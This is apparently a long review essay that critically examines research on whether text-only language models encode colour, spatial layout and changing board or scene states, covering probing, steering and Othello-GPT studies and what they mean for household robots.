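In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) used 953,522 named colours from a website where anybody can name a colour. The names include "mathematically perfect purple" and "mysterious skyscape". They scored the names for subjectivity and concreteness and repeated the linear mapping with BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The match with colour space was low overall, and it was lower for more subjective names. FastText was again competitive with the other models.

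This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the best possible score must also be lower for subjective names. Nobody could place "mysterious skyscape" on a colour chart with much confidence. Without knowing how much lower the best possible score is, one can't tell whether the models handle subjective names worse or the names contain less information.

In the same study's second experiment, the models saw a few examples and then completed a comparison between two colour names, such as "rotten meat red is (blank) than ripe red pepper". They often ranked the right comparative first out of 81, and the subjectivity of the names made little difference. I would want a guessing baseline here too, since a model that always chose "darker" or "lighter" would presumably often be right.

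The newest colour study, also by Loyola and colleagues, covers text-only models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters, namely Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Gemma 2. It uses a method related to similarity analysis that compares the similarities themselves and not just their ranks. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated arrangements score near 0. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the models' best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and their final layers between 0.08 and 0.17. Peak scores were three to four times higher for descriptions containing a basic colour word ("bright red") than for those without one ("dull teal").

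For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the best layer was layer 0, where the model has only looked up each token's stored list of numbers and has not yet combined the lists. These models therefore represent colour best in their vocabulary table, much as fastText did, and less accurately in later layers. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the later layers lose colour similarity because they are preparing the next word. This is plausible, and it would mean that the low final scores don't show a lack of colour information in the models.

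The paper also reports probes trained to sort descriptions into warm and cool colours. Those trained on Mistral's activations reached 96.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance. Chance is a low baseline here, because about 62% of the English descriptions contain a basic colour word, and a program that only labelled "red" as warm and "blue" as cool would get most of those right. The paper argues that probes work better on layers with a better colour map, but only 12.5% of its 120 correlations were statistically significant, and about 5% would be expected to be significant by chance.

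### The colours of things

Household instructions are more likely to involve the typical colour of an object, such as a banana, than the similarity between teal and turquoise. Reporting bias should seriously distort what models learn about these typical colours, because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

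Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with colour mentions in the books and with the predictions of text-only models. The books named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. For single-colour objects, the models' predictions correlated more strongly with the word counts (0.63 on average) than with people's judgements (0.40). Probes on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, came closer to people's judgements than probes on the text-only models (0.64 against 0.55). Paik and colleagues concluded that text-only training is inherently limited.

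A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger text-only models on the same objects, using prompts like "It is known that most bananas have the color". Given five examples first, GPT-3 named the typical colour of 82.3% of the single-colour objects, and Google's PaLM 80.8%. Answering from the book counts would have scored 43.9%, and the best of the older models scored 42.9%. Of the ten PaLM errors they examined, only one was a clear mistake (red picnic baskets). The rest came from ambiguous questions or from how the dataset was made.

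So at least for typical colours, reporting bias was mostly a weakness of small models. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because writers don't put unusual colours after words like "most", so a model that has learned how "most" works can discount mentions of green bananas. They also concede that the books are not the models' training data, and that longer passages may state the colours. Either way, the models answered correctly, and answers have an advantage over probe scores because a model can't answer without using whatever information it has.

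Vision-language models also have trouble with colour in images. *ColorBench* (2025), a set of colour tasks for these models, reports that people beat all 32 models on every task that both attempted. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that when an object has an unexpected colour, most models name it correctly only about 30% of the time. It attributes the errors either to a failure to attach the colour to the right object or to interference from what the model expects, such as that bananas are yellow.

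### People who have never seen colour

The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). Bedny thinks conversation conveys this kind of understanding better than it conveys arbitrary facts about marigolds. This roughly reverses the idea, usually traced to the philosopher John Locke, that a person born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss what colour is really about. People born blind can also reason about objects they have never heard of, as Barratt describes in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many also share the association of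 red with hot and blue with cold.

This is good evidence that people can learn a great deal about colours without seeing them. It is weaker evidence about language models, because blind people have touched hot stoves and peeled bananas. On Harnad's view, they have a grounded set of words to build on, which a text-trained model lacks.

The results for colourblind people are more telling. In a 1992 experiment, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, participants ranked pairs of nine colours by similarity. When they had only the names to go by, colourblind people produced the same colour circle as everybody else. When they saw the actual colours, their circle collapsed along the line from red to green. Their arrangement of the words was correct, and it did not help them see the difference. (The totally blind participants' rankings, made from names, all fell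 outside the range of people with normal colour vision, so language had not taught them quite the same circle.)

The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* describes a 2025 study that asked people with normal colour vision, colourblind people, painters and ChatGPT to assign colours to abstract words and interpret phrases such as "a very pink party". Colourblind people and those with normal colour vision gave very similar answers, and painters gave the explanations with the most perceptual detail. ChatGPT's associations were repeatable, but it often failed when it had to explain them, reverse them or interpret an unfamiliar metaphor. It's unclear what these results imply for goals about physical states, such as the state of a kitchen, and ChatGPT's failures may have as much to do with explaining metaphors as with colour.

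People can also have information without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an older study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to sort the foods into groups. A probe for colour would presumably have scored well on those participants.

### Bring the red cup

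Suppose a robot's language model has a perfect colour map, and somebody tells the robot to bring the red cup. The speaker probably had a reason to say "red". *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* reviews research which found that people tend to mention the colour of things that come in many colours, like cups, and to leave it out for things like bananas. So there are likely to be other cups nearby.

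A model doesn't need the map to find the red cup in a written list with a red cup and a blue cup on it, because the word in the instruction matches a word in the list. The map matters when the list has a maroon cup and a turquoise one. Maroon is nearer to red, so a model with the right distances can pick the maroon cup, where a program matching words would find nothing. But if the choice is between a maroon cup and a white one with red stripes, the answer depends on how people apply colour words to patterned objects, which a better map of the colours wouldn't show.

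If the robot uses a camera instead of the list, it can end up like the colourblind participants. Its language model may have red and green on opposite sides of the circle while the part that processes the image confuses them, so the robot brings the green cup to someone who asked for the red one. No test of colour words would catch this error of perception. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, similarly notes that someone born blind can know that red is closer to orange than to green and still be unable to match a shirt to trousers by colour.

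An experimenter could test separately whether the model uses its map. If the list includes a maroon cup and an orange cup, they could shift the activations for "red" towards "orange" and see whether the goal changes from the maroon cup to the orange one. If it doesn't, the model is choosing the cup in some other way, even if a probe can read the colours accurately.

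## Reading space from a model's activations

A model can remember where places are, for example that Paris is north of Marseille. It can also work out how objects are arranged from a description it has just read, such as a list of what is where in a kitchen. A robot mostly needs the second ability, because no training text records where the mug in a particular kitchen is today. The best-known results concern remembered geography, which is easier to test because answers can be checked against an atlas.

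### Remembered places

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of text-only models. They fed the models three sets of place names, with 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 from the United States and 19,838 from New York City. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. On places not used to train the probes, those for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate.

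The spelling of a name can reveal a location. For example, "Iowa's Dallas County", one of the names in the data, contains the state. Garg measured how well spelling alone predicts location by estimating coordinates from fragments of two to four characters, without a language model. The table uses these predictions as the floor and sets the ceiling at 1 because the true ceiling is unknown.

| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Headroom recovered (7B, 70B) |
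|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17%, 4% |

The results for the world and the United States hold up well, but the New York result doesn't, because neither probe score is above the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, because the biggest model did best on New York. Garg points out that a bigger model may simply make better use of borough names and numbers.

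A probe can beat the spelling baseline even if the model doesn't represent where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a model might know only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn where the countries are from its training labels. To check this, they withheld a whole country, state or borough at a time from the probe's training. For each place, their error score is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is, so random predictions score 0.5. For the largest model, withholding the region raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16 for the world, from 0.12 to 0.19 for the United States and from 0.26 to 0.43 for New York City.

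The probes tended to place countries withheld from their training data in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned how places are arranged, while the probe memorises how to convert that arrangement to latitude and longitude. They conceded that the model might instead store which region each place belongs to, with regions that don't follow national borders.

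An invented map removes the clues in place names. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 numbered locations over a square 100 km wide. They trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one location to another. Before this training, a probe could not predict the locations' coordinates. Afterwards, its R² rounded to 1.00, and its average error fell from 39 km to 1.2 km. No sentence gave any coordinates, so the model had combined the pairwise relations into a single map. This is good evidence that text can teach a layout, but the training text was unusually informative, since people seldom give the distance and bearing between everyday objects.

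Another way to test whether a model has a map or only memorised facts is to ask about places it has not seen. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on Airbnb listings from Los Angeles and London to describe a location, withholding whole regions of each city. The table shows how closely the descriptions by GPT-OSS, the only text-only model, matched real ones in Los Angeles. BERTScore measures similarity in meaning.

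| How the model received the location | Places seen in training | Withheld regions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates written as text | 0.558 | 0.533 |
| Continuous encoding, in which nearby places get similar numbers | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Identifier of a grid square | 0.513 | 0.492 |

Copying the descriptions of the four nearest known places scored 0.521 in the withheld regions. A model given written coordinates therefore learned something that carried over to new areas, though less than one given the continuous encoding. These differences are small, considering that a random listing scored 0.441 on the places seen in training. The continuous encoding's lead over written coordinates was even smaller for the other two models. Before fine-tuning, two of the three models scored worse than the random listings, which may reflect style as much as geography, because random listings already have the style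 of a listing.

### Layouts stated in the prompt

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent the layout of a described scene, using sentences such as "The cup is above the table". The sentences combined 61 objects, mostly household ones, with six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). Linear probes classified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 from the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model at the end of each sentence.

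The probe's score of 1.00 is no better than that of a program that searches for "above", because the relation word is in the sentence. The probe shows that the relation can still be read from the model's activations a few words later. The model could be representing a cup over a table, or it could have kept a copy of the word.

Tehenan and colleagues have better evidence from comparing the probes' weights for different relations. A linear probe's weights for each relation define a direction in the space of activations. If the model represents something like physical space, the directions for "left" and "right" should be opposite. The table shows how many degrees each pair was from being exactly opposite at layer 24. A difference of 90° would mean that the directions are unrelated.

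| Pair | Full activations | After reduction to a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 15° | 5° |
| Above and below | 63° | 12° |
| In front and behind | 84° | 6° |

In the full activations, only left and right are clearly opposites, and "in front" and "behind" are almost unrelated. The clearer pattern of opposites appears after principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions along which the arrows differ most. This step tends to make arrows look like opposites. Any two arrows of equal length become exact opposites if one keeps only the direction in which they differ, even if they stand for unrelated words such as "cup" and "Tuesday". The effect is weaker with six arrows and three dimensions, so some of the pattern is probably real. Repeating the analysis with unrelated words would show how much of it is real.

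The test of composition has a similar weakness. Tehenan and colleagues added the average activations for "above" and "left" and compared the sum with the average for the diagonal relation "above and left". The two were 66° apart in the full activations and less than 1° apart after reduction to two dimensions. But the diagonal phrase contains both words, so a model that encoded only which words were present might also produce activations close to the sum.

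The study then tested whether the model uses these directions. Steering is a causal intervention that adds a chosen direction v to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Tehenan and colleagues did this just before the model answered a question about where an object was, and counted a success if the answer contained the intended word. In 100 attempts each, steering succeeded 100 times for "above", "below" and "left", 79 times for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens. That can't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word and did far worse.

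Even the perfect scores are ambiguous, because the added direction may just make the word "above" more likely. A more convincing test would steer the model toward representing the cup as above the table, then ask a question whose answer doesn't use the word "above", such as which of the two a drip from the ceiling would hit first.

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026), probes trained on layouts described in templated sentences also worked on freer descriptions in English, French, Italian and Spanish. Their scores were well above chance and above those for an untrained network. Varied wording makes it harder for a probe to succeed by matching a single word, but a program with a list of synonyms would be a tougher baseline than an untrained network.

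### Layouts the model has to work out

A probe can be more informative when no sentence states the answer. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote puzzles with three to ten statements of the form "B is left of A", then asked where the last object was relative to the first. No statement linked those two directly. In two other tasks, they asked which way somebody was facing after a series of turns, and what a point's coordinates were after a series of moves, rotations and other operations. The models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives the English results for the versions of Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) trained to follow instructions.

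| Task | Probe R², Qwen | Probe R², Llama | Correct answers, Qwen | Correct answers, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 0.37 | 0.38 | 49% | 4% |
| Facing direction | about 0 | about 0 | 28% | 2% |
| Final coordinates | 0.40 | 0.39 | 62% | 2% |

(For Qwen's final coordinates, the paper's text gives a lower figure of about 0.25.)

An and colleagues conclude that the models encode positions, but that this encoding is fragile, specific to each task and only weakly linked to the models' decisions. The probe scores peaked in the middle layers and dropped sharply towards the final ones, and the tasks shared only 12 to 18% of their spatial features. Llama's positions were as readable as Qwen's, but it gave almost no correct answers. Its scores are far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so it probably failed to answer in the required format, and the scores provide little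 evidence about how it uses spatial information.

The relative-position score may also be cheaper than it looks. Consider a program that ignores which object is which and adds up the direction words, counting +1 for each "right", −1 for each "left", and so on. In these puzzles each new object is placed next to a randomly chosen earlier one, so only some of the statements lie on the chain from the first object to the last. If a puzzle has S statements, of which L lie on the chain on average, the program's total predicts the relative position with

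R² = L / S

If every permitted earlier object is equally likely, L is 2.25 for puzzles with three statements and about 3.1 for those with ten. R² therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.31. Over all lengths it is about 0.42, which is higher than either model's probe scores. As with the New York places, the probe result cannot show that the models combine the relations. The same program would presumably beat guessing on the questions too.

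The interventions are stronger evidence. In the coordinates task, An and colleagues replaced Qwen's activations with ones from a different spatial state, and the answers shifted towards the positions that the new state implied. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers. So the model uses something in its middle layers to compute the result, regardless of which baseline is right for the probes. The computation may be closer to arithmetic than to spatial reasoning, since a substantial fraction of the errors in this task were purely arithmetical.

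They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on coordinates and 29% on facing direction, while removing non-spatial ones had a negligible effect. The 29% must be a relative reduction, because Qwen answered at most 28% of the facing-direction questions correctly, so accuracy fell to about 20%. Qwen was close to guessing on this task, and the probes had found no facing direction in its activations. The features may have been related more to its tendency to answer "north" or "east" than to tracking turns.

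The format of a spatial description also matters. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested how well Llama models could move a marker to a goal on a five-by-five grid when the same information was given as coordinates, a drawn grid or prose. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of trials with its best coordinate format and 30% with its best non-coordinate format. Probes trained on its activations for one format mostly failed on the others, although some individual units responded to the marker's position in every format. The 90-billion-parameter model succeeded in 98% of trials with coordinates, and the two largest models exceeded 74% in every format. A robot that relies on a small language model might therefore interpret a list of coordinates correctly but misinterpret a prose description of the same room.

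### Whose "behind"?

Suppose a user and a robot face each other across a table with a plain box in the middle. The user hands the robot a cup and asks it to put the cup behind the box.

```
          robot
   A  (behind, as the user sees it)
          [box]
   B  (behind, as the robot sees it)
          user
```

The user probably means A. A robot that takes its own viewpoint will put the cup at B, in plain view of the user.

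*FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tests how models handle such differences. Following linguists, it distinguishes a relative frame of reference, which depends on an observer's viewpoint, from an intrinsic one, which depends on the object's own front and back. Because a chair has a back, "behind the chair" can mean the same spot for everybody in the room. "Behind the box" depends on an observer if the box is plain and has no back, and the instruction doesn't specify an observer. Since a box is also a container, "to the left of the box" can even mean the left side of its interior.

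In the part of the test where each description stated its viewpoint, the models had to answer "left", "right", "front" or "back" from the same viewpoint or another one. When both the description and the question used the camera's viewpoint, and the first object was outside the second, Qwen2 answered 94.5% correctly without examples, GPT-4o 79.7% and Llama 3 only 44.8%. When the models had to convert from the camera's viewpoint to the object's, none of the three scored above 55.5% with any style of prompting.

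Llama 3 often confused left and right. According to Premsri and Kordjamshidi, it reversed them when changing perspective, whereas people typically reverse only front and back in such descriptions. A lack of visual training is a poor explanation for these errors. Premsri and Kordjamshidi suspect that it contributed, and describe Llama 3 as the only one of the three models without such training. But Qwen2 is also text-only (Qwen2-VL is a separate model that reads images), and it had the highest score when no conversion was needed.

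Qwen2's high score may not reflect much understanding of viewpoint either. Premsri and Kordjamshidi suspect that the model often just repeats the direction word in the description. This fits its drop from 94.5% to 28.7% when the question switched to the object's viewpoint. A model that does this would score perfectly on Tehenan and colleagues' probe, because "behind" would be easy to read from its activations, but it could still choose the wrong side of the box.

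Ambiguity about direction in everyday language remains a problem even for models trained on images. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026), which addresses it in vision-language models, describes it as largely unsolved and warns that it can lead robots to make unsafe movements.

Some of these errors come from missing information. If a written description of the room gives the positions of the box and the cup but not the user's, A and B both fit the instruction, and even a perfect reader would have to guess or ask. If the description also gives the positions of the user and the robot, A is the sensible reading, and a model that still chooses B has misread the goal.

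## Tracking a state that changes: board games and described scenes

A user who says "put the mug back" wants the mug returned to where it was before someone moved it. A model needs the mug's earlier position to work out that goal state, and a robot needs its current position to fetch it. If the model has only a description of the kitchen at breakfast and a log of later events, it has to update the description with each event.

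Much of the evidence on whether training on text can teach a model to track a changing state comes from board games. They are convenient because the rules determine the true state after every move, so researchers can check a network's record of the board square by square.

### A network that has seen only move lists

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. A new disc has to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Here Black plays on the right-hand square:

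```
before:   B  W  W  .
after:    B  B  B  B
```

The written record of this move gives only the right-hand square, so a reader has to work out from the earlier moves that two white discs have turned black.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the middle four, and its only task was to predict the next token. The training data contained no description of the rules or of the grid that the squares form. One version was trained on about 140,000 games by championship players, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

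After training on the random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers retrained the network without any games that began with one specific opening move, out of the four possible.

They then trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. The lowest error rate for the version trained on championship games was 9.4%.

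To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited its internal representation of the board. They stopped the network partway through its computation, adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and let it continue. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position after the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards are better evidence, because the network can't have memorised replies to positions that never occur.

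A network can encode the board without using that information to choose its moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the experiment on smaller networks and found a board code even in a single-layer network, but that network did not use the code to choose its moves, while a four-layer network did.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works after all if it classifies squares relative to the current player. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were right about 75% of the time. On the same network, probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the current player's colour, reached 99.6% accuracy.

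The wording matters because of how the turns alternate. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × p = 1. Suppose the activations contain both numbers. A linear probe can only compute

am + bp + k

and it needs the result to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The black cases are (m, p) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their results add up to 2k, so k must be positive. The white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, although the colour follows from the two numbers. The network's own version suits its task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

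Because the model encodes the board linearly, adding a vector to its activations is enough to edit its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" at every layer. The model's predictions then had 0.10 errors on average when compared with the legal moves on the new board, against 2.72 without the edit. When they erased a disc by adding the direction for "empty", the average was 0.02 errors.

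Garg rechecked these probes in 2026 by the share of the headroom they recover. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used features that record which player placed each disc but never flip any, and these already predict 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, so its share is

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

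and it provides no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99 over a floor of 0.81 and recovered 92% of the headroom. (The rounded scores would give 95%.) The untrained network that served as the original baseline was too lenient, since even the nonlinear probes got only about 74% of its squares right, fewer than the simple features do.

The nonlinear probe is harder to judge. Garg's version recovered 45% of the headroom, for an accuracy of about 89%, whereas the original probe's 1.7% error would correspond to about 92% of the headroom. Some of what looks like a property of the network therefore depends on how well the probe was trained.

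The negative score also shows that a probe can miss information a model contains. An and colleagues tested models on turning puzzles and found no facing direction in the models' activations. Those models may well have lost track of the turns, but a probe for "north" could also fail because a model stores "left of where I started", just as the probe for black and white failed.

Othello-GPT doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, increasingly so towards the end of the game. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board in these late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use shortcuts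 alongside that representation.

### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven model families on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

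Pretraining on ordinary language did not help. When trained on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 predicted illegal moves 49% of the time if it started from scratch and 74% if it was pretrained. Most of the other models also did worse with pretraining at that data size, and the gap disappeared with the full data.

Yuan and Søgaard also used linear maps to align the activations of different models, and report matches of up to 99%. They call this unsupervised grounding and count it as evidence against Harnad's and Bender and Koller's arguments. The matches are good evidence that different networks learn similar representations of the board, but agreement among models trained on move lists doesn't connect any of them to a physical board. As with the compass words, the layout remains ambiguous. Someone with only the lists could arrange the squares in four ways, because a half turn of the board, or a reflection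 in either diagonal, leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged.

In a household, unlike in Othello, the same words can describe different states depending on local habits. In a home that uses the dishwasher as a cupboard, "she put the plates in the dishwasher" describes clean plates. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built a version of this problem by training each network on two games with different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, so the same list of moves can be legal in both games but produce different boards.

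The networks mostly used one shared representation of the board for both games. A probe direction taken from one game edited the board in the other almost as well as that game's own direction. In another test, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, and the network in effect learned one board under both sets of names. The probe directions for the two sets looked unrelated (a similarity of 0.03), but rotating one set to fit the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

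Where the rules conflicted, a small mechanism in the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers determined which game's rules the network followed. Before any move revealed which game was being played, the network split the probability it gave to moves legal in only one game almost evenly, with 48% going to standard Othello. Steering the mechanism raised this share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

The result was different for a variant in which trapped discs disappear. Random play in that game soon breaks the standard rules, so Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of 20 million such games to fit both sets of rules after ten moves. When they gave the network longer lists of moves that did fit both, a probe at the fifth layer read the standard board correctly on 99% of squares and the variant's board on only 67%. The network still tracked the more likely game, but its record of the other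 had degraded. That is reasonable given its training, but a model that tracked kitchens this way would direct a robot to wash plates that were already clean. These small networks were trained on equal mixtures of two games, so it is unknown how far the finding extends to large language models.

### Legal moves from an incoherent map

A model can choose legal moves without knowing much about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards, even though it has no information about the board.

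They propose two stricter tests, called compression and distinction. In the compression test, the model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. In the distinction test, the two sequences lead to different states, and the model should recognise continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other.

They applied the tests to networks trained on taxi journeys through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The journeys followed shortest routes, shortest routes with some noise added to represent traffic, or random walks. Nearly all the networks' next turns were legal, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

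The table shows their results on the stricter tests, along with those of the two versions of Othello-GPT. A detour replaces the network's chosen move with a random legal one, and the network must continue from there. The last two columns give the share of journeys or games that stayed legal throughout.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal, no detours | Legal, 10% detours |
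|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The compression test is strict because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and counted a single disagreement as failure. A network that gave conflicting results on only 2.3% of continuations would pass about half the time, since 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 may reflect a fairly good map with scattered errors, which would be consistent with its success with detours. However, the street map that Vafa, Chen and colleagues reconstructed from its journeys had impossible streets and flyovers, and differed from the real map much more than a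 map built from correct journeys with errors added at the same rate.

That explanation does not apply to the networks trained on purposeful behaviour. Forcing one move in ten ruined nearly all their journeys and games. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) also used random play to test a network trained on real Othello games. The network tended to make legal moves where its attention weights, which control how much each move influences the others, encoded a clear causal structure among the moves, and that structure was missing where it made illegal ones.

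It isn't certain that purpose is the cause, because the random data sets were also larger. The effects of purpose and size can't be separated in Othello, where there were 20 million random games and about 140,000 championship games. The taxi data offer slight evidence that variety matters more than quantity. There were about ten times as many noisy routes as plain shortest ones (31 million against 2.9 million), but the network trained on the noisy routes was no better with detours. Writing about homes is closer to championship play than to random moves, since people mostly describe doing sensible things. An unusual event, such as a toddler putting the remote control in the fridge, is comparable to a detour.

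### What carries over to a new task

Household instructions often concern things that mattered little for predicting text. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use the board position when they learn a new task. They gave each Othello position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on small sets of labelled games, and examined how the networks labelled other games. A network that relies on the board should give two games the same label if they end in the same position.

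Scores range from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. A transformer, the type of network used for Othello-GPT, scored 0.70 at grouping identical boards whether or not it had learned Othello beforehand. At telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62 with the earlier training and 0.84 without. Four other types of network improved at grouping identical boards after learning the game, but all of them got worse at telling different boards apart.

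Networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong but the set of legal moves right, so it had recovered enough of the board for its original task. They found something similar in physics. A network predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), but the forces it produced after fine-tuning followed a different nonsensical law in each sample of solar systems.

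This is compatible with probes reading the board with 99.6% accuracy. The activations can contain the board along with much else, such as the order of the moves, and a few labelled games may do little to make a network use the board rather than the other information. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model as one where a simple function can read the state from the network's activations. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read the state from the input, and "causal" if it helps determine the output. The definition deliberately excludes the accuracy of the output, because a lookup table could play noughts and crosses perfectly without modelling anything.

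Both approaches are useful, but somebody with a robot in the kitchen depends more on behaviour. A text-trained model may keep track of which room the mug is in, because stories tend to mention that again, but lose track of whether its handle sticks out over the edge of the counter. The model could still continue a story, but it would lack the detail needed to make the kitchen safe.

### Beakers, chests and boxes

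Descriptions in ordinary language are closer than move lists to the household case. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested two text-only models, BART and T5. Some of the texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Others came from text adventure games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. If a chest contains only a key and the player takes it, the chest is then empty, although the text doesn't include this fact.

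The researchers fine-tuned the models on these texts and then trained probes to label facts about the current scene as true, false or unknown. The table gives the results for T5 alongside the best score from any set-up without a pretrained language model.

| What the probe had to get right | Beakers, T5 | Beakers, best baseline | Adventures, T5 | Adventures, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact about one object or pair | 75.5% | 64.9% | 96.9% | 81.8% |
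| Every fact about the whole scene | 14.3% | 1.5% | 53.8% | 14.4% |

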